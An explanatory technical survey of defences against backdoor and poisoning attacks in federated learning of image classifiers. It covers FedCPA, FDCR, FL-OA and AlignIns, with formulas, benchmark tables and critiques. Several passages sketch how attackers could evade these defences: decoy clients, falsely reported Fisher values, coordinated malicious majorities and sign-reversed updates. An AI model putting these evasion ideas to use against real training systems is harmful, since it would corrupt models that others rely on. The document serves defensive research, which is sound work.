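If one client's top set is {1, 2, 3, 4} and another's is {1, 2, 3, 5}, they share three of the five parameters that appear in either set, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.6. A client with the set {1, 6, 7, 8} shares only one of seven with the first client, so their similarity is about 0.14. Two random sets, each containing 1% of the parameters, would have a similarity of about 0.005, so even a modest overlap is far more than chance would produce.

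The server also checks whether the two clients put their shared parameters in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of shared parameters and d is the difference between a parameter's ranks in the two models. If the clients with {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5} agree on the order of their three shared parameters, ρ is 1. If they swap parameters 1 and 2, ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The lowest possible value, for opposite orders, is −1. FedCPA rescales the correlation to run from 0 to 1, like the Jaccard similarity.

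The server does the same for the bottom sets and adds the four numbers. With T for a client's top set and B for its bottom set,

sim(i, j) = J(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) + J(Bᵢ, Bⱼ) + ρ(top) + ρ(bottom).

The maximum score is 4. If the rescaling is linear, two unrelated models still score about 1, because a correlation of zero becomes 0.5 in each of the last two terms.

Clients' parameter sets overlap partly because every client starts the round from the same weights, regardless of how it then trains. A weight very close to zero that changes only slightly, for example, has a tiny score in any client's model. A malicious client shares these parameters too, but differs in how much its training alters the sets beyond this common starting point.

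*FedMID* (2024) argues against comparing parameters at all, because two networks with different parameters can compute the same function and two with similar parameters can behave differently. It compares the models' intermediate outputs instead. The first problem is less serious for FedCPA, since all clients start from the same global model and a given position in the list still refers to the same connection. The second does apply, because FedCPA compares only 2% of the parameters and misses a change to the other 98% unless it alters which parameters are in the top and bottom sets.

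### From similarity to aggregation weight

Each client receives a normality score. With m clients in the round, it is

N(i) = sim(i, previous global model) + (1/m) Σⱼ sim(i, j).

The second term is the client's average similarity to the clients in the round. Alone, it could mislead the server if most of the sampled clients were malicious, because they would resemble one another. Han and colleagues therefore added the first term, which counts as much as all the clients together. This helps only if the previous global model is reasonably clean. Once a backdoor is established in that model, comparing clients with it may favour those that planted the backdoor.

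The server turns normality scores into aggregation weights in three steps.

1. It rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: s = (N − N_min) / (N_max − N_min).
2. It computes ln(s / (1 − s)) + 0.5 and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This is the client's weight λ.
3. It multiplies each update by its weight, adds the results and divides by the number of clients whose weight is above zero.

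The logarithm makes the second step close to a yes-or-no decision. A client gets a weight of 0 if its scaled score is below 1/(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38, a weight of 1 if the score is above about 0.62, and a partial weight only in between.

Comparing two rounds shows another consequence of the min-max scaling in the first step. Suppose client C is malicious in one round and honest in the other and, for simplicity, that the other clients' normality scores stay the same.

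| Client | Score, C malicious | Scaled | Weight | Score, C honest | Scaled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 4.85 | 0.93 | 1 | 4.85 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| C | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 4.75 | 0.17 | 0 |
| D | 4.90 | 0.95 | 1 | 4.90 | 0.67 | 1 |
| E | 4.70 | 0.85 | 1 | 4.70 | 0.00 | 0 |

The server removes C when it is malicious and keeps the other clients at full weight. When C is honest, the server discards both C and E and halves B's weight, although all five scores lie within 0.30 of one another. The client with the lowest score always gets a weight of 0, however small the differences, because the scaling compares each client with the others in its round rather than with a fixed standard. Clients with unusual data are the most likely to score lowest, and if the same ones do so round after round, the global model learns little from them.

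The same scaling might let an attacker use a decoy. Suppose the honest clients score between 4.7 and 5.0 and one malicious client scores 4.0. Without a decoy, the malicious client scores lowest and gets a weight of 0. If the attacker has a second client send an absurd update that scores 1.0, that client gets the weight of 0 instead, while the first client's scaled score rises to 0.75 and its weight to 1. The original experiments do not include mixed attacks of this kind.

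FedCPA's weight formula comes from FoolsGold, a defence from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018). Sybils are fake clients controlled by one attacker, and FoolsGold assumes that they resemble one another more than honest clients do because they share an objective. It therefore reduces the weight of clients that are too similar, while FedCPA reduces the weight of those that are too different. FoolsGold also divides its values by the highest one instead of using min-max scaling, so at least one client keeps full weight and no client automatically gets zero.

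In FoolsGold, the logarithm spares honest clients that are slightly similar to others. Han and colleagues say they use it for a similar reason, to avoid penalising honest clients too heavily for low similarity. But in FedCPA low similarity counts against a client, so the formula treats low scores more harshly than using the scaled score directly would. A client with a scaled score of 0.3 gets a weight of 0 instead of 0.3.

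FoolsGold also contains an early form of parameter selection. It can restrict or weight its comparison by the size of the parameters in the global model's output layer, so that attackers cannot hide their similarity by changing irrelevant parameters. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* excluded the deeper layers because their parameters do not map directly to output probabilities. FedCPA, by contrast, ranks the parameters of the whole network.

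### Results against backdoors

The main tests ran for 100 rounds with 20 clients, four of them malicious. In each round, half of the clients were sampled and trained ResNet18 for one pass over their own data. Besides CIFAR-10, the tests used SVHN (about 73,000 training images of digits) and TinyImageNet (100,000 images in 200 classes). The pollution ratio is the fraction of malicious clients' training examples that are poisoned.

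The eight baselines included plain FedAvg, the geometric median and the other rules in the table. ResidualBase assigns a confidence to each parameter of an update according to how far that parameter is from a median-based estimate. The table gives main-task accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ratio 0.5 | CIFAR-10, ratio 0.8 | TinyImageNet, ratio 0.5 | TinyImageNet, ratio 0.8 |
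|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 72.1 / 71.0 | 69.3 / 50.9 | 39.5 / 96.6 | 38.8 / 96.1 |
| Median | 65.6 / 77.8 | 62.4 / 70.6 | 32.5 / 96.1 | 31.5 / 96.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 70.1 / 51.4 | 71.4 / 19.0 | 39.3 / 97.2 | 37.9 / 97.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 69.9 / 63.8 | 69.0 / 40.4 | 37.1 / 74.6 | 36.3 / 19.0 |
| FoolsGold | 45.5 / 54.3 | 49.1 / 46.8 | 24.3 / 92.4 | 28.5 / 69.1 |
| Norm bounding | 68.2 / 61.2 | 64.9 / 53.1 | 36.6 / 96.7 | 35.7 / 97.1 |
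| Geometric median | 72.8 / 56.4 | 70.1 / 44.8 | 37.1 / 93.9 | 36.3 / 11.4 |
| ResidualBase | 70.6 / 59.9 | 69.9 / 54.0 | 39.6 / 96.9 | 38.6 / 96.2 |
| FedCPA | 68.8 / 21.9 | 72.3 / 12.5 | 30.1 / 43.2 | 38.7 / 4.8 |

FedCPA had the lowest attack success rate in all four columns. It did best at a pollution ratio of 0.8, where the attack largely failed on both datasets and accuracy did not suffer. The SVHN results barely distinguish the defences, because the success rate was only 22% with no defence and about 21% with FedCPA. Some of those successes may be test images that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class.

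The results at a ratio of 0.5 are weaker. On TinyImageNet the backdoor still worked on 43.2% of triggered images, and accuracy fell to 30.1%, more than nine points below plain averaging. In the paper's summary, the improvement over the next-best defence is a factor of three on CIFAR-10 and two on TinyImageNet, but the reported attack success rates (51.4% versus 21.9% and 74.6% versus 43.2%) give factors of 2.3 and 1.7.

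Results also varied widely around the 43.2% average, with a standard deviation of 44.7 points over the ten rounds. That is close to the maximum possible for a percentage with this mean, so the backdoor must have worked almost perfectly in some rounds and hardly at all in others. An attacker who needs only one good round would have succeeded. At a ratio of 0.8, the standard deviation was only 1.4 points.

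FedCPA does better against clients with more poisoned data. A client that trains on less of it stays closer to honest training, so its parameter rankings probably differ less from those of honest clients. The tests did not include poisoning ratios below 0.5, which an attacker trying to avoid detection would be likely to use.

In further backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, FedCPA kept the lowest attack success rate as the researchers varied the number of malicious clients, the total number of clients and the data skew. They do not report repeated runs of the main tests. The spread they give is over the last ten rounds, so it does not show how much the results would change if the data were randomly divided again.

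### Results against untargeted attacks

FedCPA has no clear advantage over the best baselines against untargeted attacks. Each entry below gives FedCPA's accuracy, then the best baseline's.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, ratio 0.8 | 74.9 / 73.6 (ResidualBase) | 93.2 / 92.7 (geometric median) | 36.8 / 36.5 (geometric median) |
| Label flipping, ratio 1.0 | 74.4 / 73.0 (Multi-Krum) | 93.2 / 92.6 (Multi-Krum) | 34.9 / 36.3 (geometric median) |
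| Gaussian noise | 74.8 / 74.6 (ResidualBase) | 93.6 / 93.7 (ResidualBase) | 36.1 / 37.0 (ResidualBase) |

No difference exceeds 1.4 points, while FedCPA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by two to three points from round to round. FedCPA is more consistent, however, since no single baseline does best throughout. Its average rank among the nine methods across all the tests was 1.8, compared with 3.3 for the geometric median. Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so a lead of 0.1 points on SVHN counts as much as a lead of 30 points on CIFAR-10.

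Some baselines did surprisingly badly, such as Multi-Krum, which reached only 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the noise attack. In this attack, malicious clients sent random values with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 11 million coordinates, such an update has a length of about 166, and two of them are about 235 apart, so a distance filter should be able to reject them. Sampling may be the reason it did not. With four malicious clients out of 20 and ten sampled per round, two are malicious on average, but 29% of rounds include three or four. A filter that always removed two updates would then admit at least one noise update. The appendix is not enough to confirm this explanation, as it states only that the server knew an upper bound on the number of attackers when configuring Multi-Krum and norm bounding.

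FoolsGold's drop to 13.9% on CIFAR-10 under the noise attack is easier to explain. The malicious clients send independent noise vectors that do not resemble one another, so FoolsGold treats these clients as the diverse ones and reduces the weight of honest clients instead.

A training round on CIFAR-10 took 96 seconds with FedCPA, compared with 87 for plain averaging and 185 for ResidualBase. With ten clients per round, the server compares 45 pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, so a round with 1,000 clients would require almost 500,000 comparisons.

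All of these tests use the same three attacks: a backdoor triggered by a small patch, label flipping and Gaussian noise. The appendix repeats the rank analysis on more datasets and varies the settings for label flipping, but adds no other type of attack. Han and colleagues did not test reversed or enlarged updates, triggers made of natural features such as racing stripes, or an attacker who knows about FedCPA and trains a model to keep the expected rankings.

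### Which parts of the comparison matter

To find out which comparisons FedCPA needs, the researchers removed them one at a time on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Accuracy under backdoor attack | Attack success rate | Accuracy under label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FedCPA | 72.3% | 12.5% | 74.9% |
| Without top sets | 70.4% | 18.9% | 74.0% |
| Without bottom sets | 60.5% | 36.8% | 67.6% |
| Without the previous global model | 68.8% | 24.1% | 74.8% |
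| Without the other clients | 65.0% | 20.2% | 72.4% |

The least important parameters are more useful for detection than the most important ones. Leaving the top sets out of the comparison raises the attack success rate by about six points, while leaving out the bottom sets nearly triples it. Under label flipping, a server that compares only the most important parameters has an accuracy of 67.6%, lower than the 69.8% of a server with no defence, presumably because it rejects too many honest clients.

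Han and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that poisoning uses idle parameters. The result fits the hypothesis, but it shows only that the bottom sets help to identify malicious clients. The bottom sets could help simply because they are very similar across honest clients, so any unusual training stands out there.

The comparison with the previous global model also proved useful, since removing it almost doubled the attack success rate. It was meant to guard against a malicious majority among the sampled clients, but that could not occur with four malicious clients and ten sampled, so the benefit must have come from something else. One possible reason is that the global model combines the training of many clients, which makes it a steadier reference than a handful of clients with skewed data.

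FedCPA is very sensitive to k, the share of parameters in each set.

| k | Accuracy under backdoor attack | Attack success rate | Accuracy under label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 71.4% |
| 1% | 72.3% | 12.5% | 74.9% |
| 2% | 67.7% | 15.6% | 74.0% |
| 5% | 60.2% | 51.6% | 74.3% |

With no defence, the same backdoor had a success rate of 50.9%, and accuracy was 69.3%. So at both 0.5% and 5%, FedCPA did not reduce the attack success rate, and it lowered accuracy by eight or nine points.

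The paper suggests that small sets contain too little evidence, while large ones include parameters whose importance varies with each client's data. The second reason follows from its finding that ranks in the middle of the list are less stable. The first is harder to accept, because 0.5% of ResNet18 is still 55,000 parameters in each set, more than enough to measure an overlap precisely. Part of the jump from 12.5% to 63.4% could also be due to chance, because without a defence the success rate of this backdoor varied by 25 points from round to round.

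An operator could not choose k from these success rates, since measuring them requires the attacker's trigger. Main-task accuracy was also highest at 1%, so it offers some guidance, but only if the server has clean test data and is under a similar attack while it tries different values. Han and colleagues report this comparison only for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and the best k could differ for another network or dataset.

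## Scoring importance by Fisher information or deviation from the majority

FedCPA calculates a parameter's importance from its change and its final value, which don't directly measure how strongly the model's predictions depend on that parameter. The defence FDCR uses Fisher information, which measures this dependence, to weight the coordinates of each update. FL-OA, a more recent defence, selects the coordinates where a client's change is large or differs from the other clients' changes.

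### Fisher information

An image classifier gives each possible label a probability. For one training example, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label shows how quickly that log-probability rises as a given parameter increases. The diagonal Fisher information of parameter n is the average square of this gradient over N examples:

F[n] = (1/N) Σⱼ (∂ log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, θ) / ∂θ[n])²,

where p(yⱼ | xⱼ, θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the label yⱼ of example xⱼ. If each parameter n changes by a small amount δ[n], the model's predictions shift by about

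½ Σₙ F[n] · δ[n]²,

measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. So a small change to a parameter with a high Fisher value can alter the predictions considerably.

The parameter that changes most in training need not have the highest Fisher value. Take a model with two parameters and a client with four training examples, which give these gradients:

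| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average | Fisher value (average square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Parameter 2 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

A training step with a learning rate of 1 moves each parameter by its average gradient. Parameter 1 changes six times as much as parameter 2 because its gradients have the same sign on all four examples, while those of parameter 2 nearly cancel. However, the predictions are much more sensitive to parameter 2. By the formula above, changing parameter 2 by 0.10 would affect the predictions as much as changing parameter 1 by 0.30.

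The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 120 trillion entries for a network with 11 million parameters. Defences therefore keep only the diagonal, which discards the interactions between parameters. Suppose two parameters each have a Fisher value of 1 and the entry for the pair is 0.9. Raising both by 0.1 shifts the predictions by 0.019, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount shifts them by only 0.001. The diagonal alone gives 0.010 in both cases. *Fisher-Informed Parameterwise Aggregation for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2026) criticises diagonal methods for ignoring these interactions.

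Fisher values also depend on the data and labels. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) used this to trace a backdoor. It calculated Fisher values on triggered images twice, once with the attacker's label and once with the original label, and listed the 100 most important parameters for each.

Fisher values also depend on the model's confidence. In a two-class model, the squared gradient is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label. This factor falls from 0.09 at p = 0.7 to 0.0001 at p = 0.99, so a model that has learned a backdoor almost perfectly may have low Fisher values on the triggered images.

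### How FDCR uses Fisher values

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, proposed FDCR (Fisher Discrepancy Cluster and Rescale). They argue that different parameters matter in a malicious client's model because it fits a different distribution, one that includes triggered images. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the importance values differed between the seven honest clients and the three malicious ones. But as *Fisher-Informed Parameterwise Aggregation for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data* points out, uneven data also give clients markedly different Fisher matrices. FDCR therefore works only if poisoning causes a larger difference than ordinary variation in the data does.

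A round of FDCR works as follows.

1. Each client trains its model and calculates the Fisher value of every parameter on its own data. It rescales these values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1: Iᵢ[n] = (Fᵢ[n] − min Fᵢ) / (max Fᵢ − min Fᵢ).
2. The server divides each update by the learning rate, which affects only the scale, and multiplies every coordinate by the client's importance value for it.
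3. The server averages these weighted updates, giving more weight to clients with more data. Each client's discrepancy score Vᵢ is the mean squared difference between its weighted update and this average.
4. A clustering algorithm called FINCH groups the clients by their scores. The server gives zero weight to the group with the higher average score.
5. The server returns to the unweighted updates of the remaining clients, multiplies each coordinate by 2 / (1 + e^(−Iᵢ[n])), and averages them. This factor runs from 1 for the least important parameter to 1.46 for the most important.

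The weighting can counter the dilution in the earlier million-coordinate example, where the attacker alters 1,000 coordinates and its unweighted squared length is 2.5% above an honest client's. Suppose the importance value is 1 on 1,000 coordinates and 0.01 on the rest. If the attacker alters the 1,000 coordinates with importance 1, its weighted squared length is about 24 times an honest client's. If it alters 1,000 of the others, its weighted squared length is only 0.2% above an honest client's, so the weighting makes the attack harder to detect.

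FINCH links each client to the one with the closest score and puts linked clients in the same group. Huang and colleagues chose it because it needs no preset number of groups or distance threshold. But a lone attacker also has a nearest neighbour, so FINCH always groups it with at least one honest client, however extreme its score. The reported tests don't cover this case, because they all had two or three malicious clients out of ten. They also don't include a run without attackers, which would show how often FDCR rejects clients when all of them are honest.

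### Clients report their own importance values

In FDCR, the clients calculate the Fisher values and send them to the server with their models. The server has no data to check these values against, so a malicious client can report false ones.

Suppose C in the five-client example puts 1.50 in the fourth coordinate and reports an importance of 0 for it. The server multiplies 1.50 by 0, so the change adds nothing to the discrepancy score. If C survives the clustering, the server goes back to the unweighted update. An importance of 0 now gives a factor of 1, so the full 1.50 enters the average. With five equally weighted clients, C's contribution alone moves the fourth parameter by 0.30.

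A more careful attacker could train honestly on some clean data to estimate what an honest weighted update looks like, then choose importance values that shrink its own update to match. This works for any coordinate where the malicious change has the same sign as the honest weighted value and is at least as large. For other coordinates, the attacker can report an importance of 0.

Huang and colleagues criticise defences that run on the clients because malicious clients can refuse to follow them. FDCR has a similar weakness, since its detection step relies on honest calculations by the clients it judges. The paper does not test what happens when clients send false reports. Two of its authors later worked on *SPMC* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which warns that adaptive attackers can bypass defences with fixed rules, though its abstract does not name FDCR.

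The same group's *Fisher Calibration for Backdoor-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning* instead compares each model's importance values on local data with those on a validation set that the clients don't control. This gives the server a reference, but calculating the local values still requires the client's data.

### FDCR against backdoors

The tests used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and USPS (handwritten digits). Ten clients trained a small convolutional network for 50 rounds. The malicious clients stamped a 2 × 6 pixel patch on the top-left corner of half their images and relabelled those images as the third class. β is the Dirichlet parameter; the data are split less evenly among clients at 0.3 than at 0.5.

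The 12 baselines included DnC, which finds outliers by singular value decomposition, and methods that use clean data on the server. The table shows selected results with three malicious clients, giving main-task accuracy followed by attack success rate, in per cent. The paper reports the backdoor's failure rate, so the attack success rate in the table is 100 minus that figure.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, β = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, β = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, β = 0.5 | Fashion-MNIST, β = 0.3 | USPS, β = 0.5 | USPS, β = 0.3 |
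|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 64.1 / 58.8 | 61.9 / 55.0 | 87.2 / 99.7 | 85.8 / 96.6 | 95.6 / 93.9 | 95.8 / 97.8 |
| Geometric median | 62.9 / 67.2 | 61.0 / 64.5 | 85.7 / 99.9 | 85.1 / 99.6 | 95.7 / 95.7 | 95.0 / 98.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 50.4 / 21.4 | 40.2 / 13.5 | 77.5 / 4.9 | 78.9 / 13.0 | 93.0 / 10.6 | 90.3 / 12.4 |
| Multi-Metrics | 54.0 / 5.7 | 41.7 / 38.5 | 79.3 / 99.9 | 79.3 / 99.9 | 93.5 / 10.2 | 82.6 / 98.4 |
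| DnC | 60.0 / 9.8 | 56.5 / 19.9 | 85.4 / 8.5 | 84.0 / 98.0 | 95.3 / 22.1 | 94.2 / 41.2 |
| FDCR | 65.6 / 9.5 | 61.3 / 6.4 | 86.9 / 11.7 | 85.6 / 10.4 | 95.8 / 10.7 | 95.4 / 22.2 |

FDCR kept the attack success rate at or below 22.2% throughout, with almost no loss of accuracy. Multi-Krum limited the backdoor about as well, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14 to 22 points below that of plain averaging. FDCR improves on this distance filter mostly by keeping more of the honest clients' contributions.

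With two malicious clients, FDCR still kept the attack success rate to about 15% or less, but its accuracy was less consistent. On CIFAR-10 with β = 0.3, it reached 54.5%, compared with 62.2% for plain averaging, perhaps because the clustering rejected honest clients. Huang and colleagues rank the methods by the average of accuracy and backdoor failure rate. FDCR ranked first in seven of the 12 settings, and FoolsGold, DnC and other methods ranked first in the others.

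The most informative test for parameter-level defences removed the Fisher weights but kept the clustering. On CIFAR-10 with three malicious clients, the attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 71.0% at β = 0.5 and from 6.6% to 27.3% at β = 0.3. These runs also left out the final rescaling. At β = 0.5, clustering on unweighted differences was worse than no defence. So in these tests the weights helped to separate the clients, at least when all of them reported honestly.

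The choice of clustering algorithm mattered just as much. When K-Means replaced FINCH on Fashion-MNIST, the attack success rate was 81.7% at β = 0.5 but only 14.0% at β = 0.3. With DBSCAN, it exceeded 99% in both settings. The choice should have mattered much less if the discrepancy scores had separated malicious clients by a wide margin in every round.

Rescaling alone did not stop the backdoor. Adding it to the clustering cut the attack success rate on Fashion-MNIST from 38.1% to 11.7% at β = 0.5, and from 47.0% to 10.4% at β = 0.3. The effect is surprisingly large for a step that rejects no clients and enlarges coordinates by at most 46%. The experiments used one fixed random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would recur with other seeds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that FDCR can't remove a backdoor that has already entered the global model.

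### FL-OA: selecting unusual changes

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, don't measure sensitivity. Their Parameter Importance Indicator uses only the updates:

PIIᵢ[n] = |Δᵢ[n]| + | |Δᵢ[n]| − m[n] | / (m[n] + ε),

where m[n] is the median size of the change to parameter n across clients, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first term is the size of the change, which the AlignIns defence uses on its own to choose coordinates. The second is the relative difference from the median. Since individual changes are usually much smaller than 1, the second term often dominates.

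FL-OA keeps the 30% of coordinates with the highest indicator in each client's update and sets the rest to zero. A separate organisation, the auditor, trains the global model on its own clean data to produce a reference update, Δ_root. The client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its selected coordinates and Δ_root, with negative values set to zero. The auditor then scales every update to the length of Δ_root, and the server averages the updates in proportion to their trust scores, so a high indicator does not by itself lower a client's weight.

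In the five-client example, client C changes the fourth coordinate by 0.20 and the median change is 0.02, so the indicator is 0.20 + 0.18 / 0.02 = 9.2. C changes the first coordinate by 0.36, but the indicator there is only 0.56 because the other clients also make large changes to it. The next table is based on two selected coordinates per client and an assumed auditor's update of (0.30, −0.12, 0.01, 0.01).

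| Client | Selected coordinates | Cosine similarity on selected coordinates | Cosine similarity on all coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| B | 1, 4 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| C (malicious) | 3, 4 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| D | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E | 3, 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The selection exposes C but also nearly eliminates the honest clients A and E. Their changes to the third and fourth parameters are tiny, but so are the medians, which makes the relative differences large. The example shows that an unusual change is not necessarily an important one. With only four coordinates, it can't show the benefit of filtering out millions of irrelevant ones, so it provides little evidence of FL-OA's accuracy on a real network.

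### Critical and complete updates on CIFAR-100

FL-OA's main evidence for selecting coordinates is a comparison on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, with three malicious and seven honest clients. Zhang, Yu and colleagues plotted the 500 highest indicator values for malicious and honest updates, and the malicious values were higher. They then compared pairs of clients by cosine similarity. The similarities differed clearly between honest and malicious clients on the critical parameters, but not clearly on all parameters together.

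The paper presents this comparison as plots and gives no error rate for telling the groups apart. The comparison also differs from the defence, which measures each client against the auditor. Each client selects its own coordinates, so two clients with different selections have a low similarity even if their complete updates agree. This could account for part of the contrast.

Testing the complete defence gives a better idea of its practical benefit. Half of the clients were malicious and either sent Gaussian noise or used Neurotoxin, an attack that in this test confines the malicious update to coordinates chosen by the size of the global model's parameters. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 with very uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1).

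| Network and attack | All coordinates | Top 70% | Top 30% | Top 30%, without the changes to local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, noise | 35.6 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 29.3 |
| ResNet18, Neurotoxin | 38.3 | 40.6 | 41.2 | 31.8 |
| ResNet50, noise | 41.5 | 42.5 | 43.9 | 33.4 |
| ResNet50, Neurotoxin | 43.9 | 44.6 | 43.0 | 33.2 |

Across these tests and eight others on more even data, using the top 30% of coordinates instead of all of them changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +4.2 points, with an average gain of about two points. FL-OA also changes how clients train, by steering training towards flatter solutions and correcting for each client's past drift from the global model. The last column shows the effect of these two changes. Removing both lowered accuracy by between 9 and 13 points in all 12 tests, far more than comparing all coordinates did.

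These training changes also complicate comparisons with other defences. On CIFAR-100 with IID data and half the clients sending noise, FL-OA reached 42.9%, compared with 30.2% for FLgym, the best baseline. But FL-OA was already 11.5 points ahead when there was no attack. For this reason, the paper warns against comparing defences by accuracy alone. It reports no attack success rates, so it is unclear whether FL-OA stops a backdoor that leaves accuracy intact.

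### What FL-OA requires of the auditor

FL-OA does not need an honest majority to calculate trust scores, because the auditor's update provides an outside reference. In one test on CIFAR-10 with IID data, 70% of clients flipped the signs of half their coordinates. FL-OA reached 66.7% accuracy, while averaging the same updates without the defence gave 19.7%.

The auditor must be honest and hold clean data suited to the task. An auditor that colludes with malicious clients could raise their trust scores or lower those of honest clients. The paper suggests averaging the scores of several independent auditors. It also assumes the main server is honest, and honest clients must follow the modified training procedure.

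The experiments took the auditor's data from the same dataset as the clients' and usually divided it the same way. With 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the auditor had only 382 images, 79% from one class. A real outside organisation might hold data that differ much more from the clients'. In a harder test, each client had just two classes, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 60% even without an attack, compared with 79% under the Dirichlet split. The drop occurred even when the auditor had all ten classes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues say this is because the training correction stops working when clients' classes barely overlap.

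Outsourcing also means two organisations see every client's update, and the paper leaves privacy protection to future work. Sending the updates to the auditor takes time too. A round lasted 7.5 minutes, compared with 4.1 for plain averaging.

### What each score can miss

A score that treats size as importance will overrate a large but harmless change. Fisher weighting largely avoids this because a parameter that barely affects the predictions has a low Fisher value, so even a large change to it has little effect on the comparison. FL-OA's indicator is likely to select such a change because it is both large and unusual. An honest client with rare data may then be trusted less, depending on whether the auditor's data push the same parameter in the same direction. FedCPA multiplies the change by the weight, so a large change to a large weight scores high whether or not the predictions depend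 on that weight.

Small changes to sensitive parameters are harder for FL-OA to detect. Suppose clients typically change a parameter by 0.10, and an attacker changes it by −0.10. The indicator does not account for sign, so its second term is zero and the score is only 0.10. The cosine comparison could reveal the reversal, but only if the parameter is among the top 30%. FDCR would emphasise the parameter if the client reported a high Fisher value for it.

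Even honestly calculated Fisher values depend on the inputs used. If no ordinary image activates a neuron, the weights leading out of it have a Fisher value of zero on ordinary data. An attacker could use that neuron for a trigger. A server that calculated Fisher values on its own clean images would then give those weights no importance, although they carry the backdoor. Calculating the values on triggered images would reveal the weights' role, but the server has no such images.

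Attackers can also coordinate by all making the same change, which in FDCR shifts the average that serves as the reference. Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data and equal importance values, and three of them add the same change d. The average moves by 0.3d, so on the changed coordinates the attackers are 0.7d away from it and the honest clients 0.3d away. With five attackers the distances are equal, and with six the honest clients are farther away. Because FDCR weights the average by dataset size, three attackers could also make the honest clients farther away by claiming to hold more than half of all the data.

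FL-OA's median has a similar limit. Suppose six out of ten clients are malicious and change a parameter by 0.20, while the honest clients change it by 0.02. The median is then 0.20, which gives the malicious clients an indicator of 0.20 and the honest ones 0.92. The indicator is therefore more likely to select the parameter for honest clients than for attackers. In FL-OA's main tests, half of the 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 20 per round, so about 40% of rounds have a malicious majority. In those rounds, the attackers can influence which coordinates the auditor examines, so only its reference is independent of them.

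## Comparing the signs of the largest changes: AlignIns

FL-OA's indicator ignores whether a parameter rose or fell, so it can miss an attacker who reverses a change without altering its size. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) proposed AlignIns in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*. This defence takes the coordinates that each client changed most and checks how often the signs of those changes match those of the majority.

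### Why signs help, and why most of them are noise

Suppose an update has one entry of 1.00 and 99 entries of 0.02. An attacker who reverses the 99 small entries changes 99 of the 100 signs, but the update keeps its length, and its cosine similarity to the original is still 0.92 because the single large entry dominates both measures.

Xu and colleagues argue that attackers hide backdoors in a similar way. A malicious client has to keep the main task working, and the weights that matter for that task tend to be large, so they can account for most of the update's length. Honest updates also shrink as training converges, which leaves an attacker little room to make large changes, but the attacker can still choose the signs of the changes it makes.

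A sign count gives every coordinate equal weight. This is also its weakness, because most coordinates of a real update barely change and their signs depend largely on chance. Suppose that 30% of coordinates have a clear common direction. On these, an honest client agrees with the majority 90% of the time and an attacker 60%. On the rest, both agree half the time. Over all coordinates, the honest client agrees on 62% and the attacker on 53%, so the gap between them falls from 30 percentage points to nine.

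AlignIns measures each client against the spread of all clients, so a smaller gap is harder to detect unless the differences between honest clients shrink equally. The unimportant coordinates add to those differences. Because related weights change together, one client's unusual data can flip the signs of thousands of tiny changes at once. If this moves honest clients' overall agreement by five points either way, a gap of nine points is hard to detect.

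### How AlignIns judges a client

The server performs these steps in each round.

1. It calculates the cosine similarity between each update and the current global model, (Δᵢ · φ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖φ‖). The result is positive if the update enlarges the model's weights overall and negative if it shrinks them.
2. It takes a vote on each coordinate n. The principal sign is the sign that most clients have there: p[n] = sgn(Σᵢ sgn(Δᵢ[n])).
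3. It selects the k coordinates with the largest absolute changes in each client's update. By default, k is 30% of all coordinates.
4. It calculates the client's masked sign agreement, the share of these k coordinates where the client's sign equals the principal sign.
5. It converts the cosine and the agreement into scores, z = (value − median) / standard deviation, with the median and standard deviation taken over all clients. It rejects a client if either score is above 1 or below −1.
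6. It clips the remaining updates to their median norm and averages them with equal weights.

AlignIns clips updates because an attacker can enlarge an update without changing any sign or angle. Its direction check compares updates with the global model, whereas the cosine filters described earlier compare them with each other.

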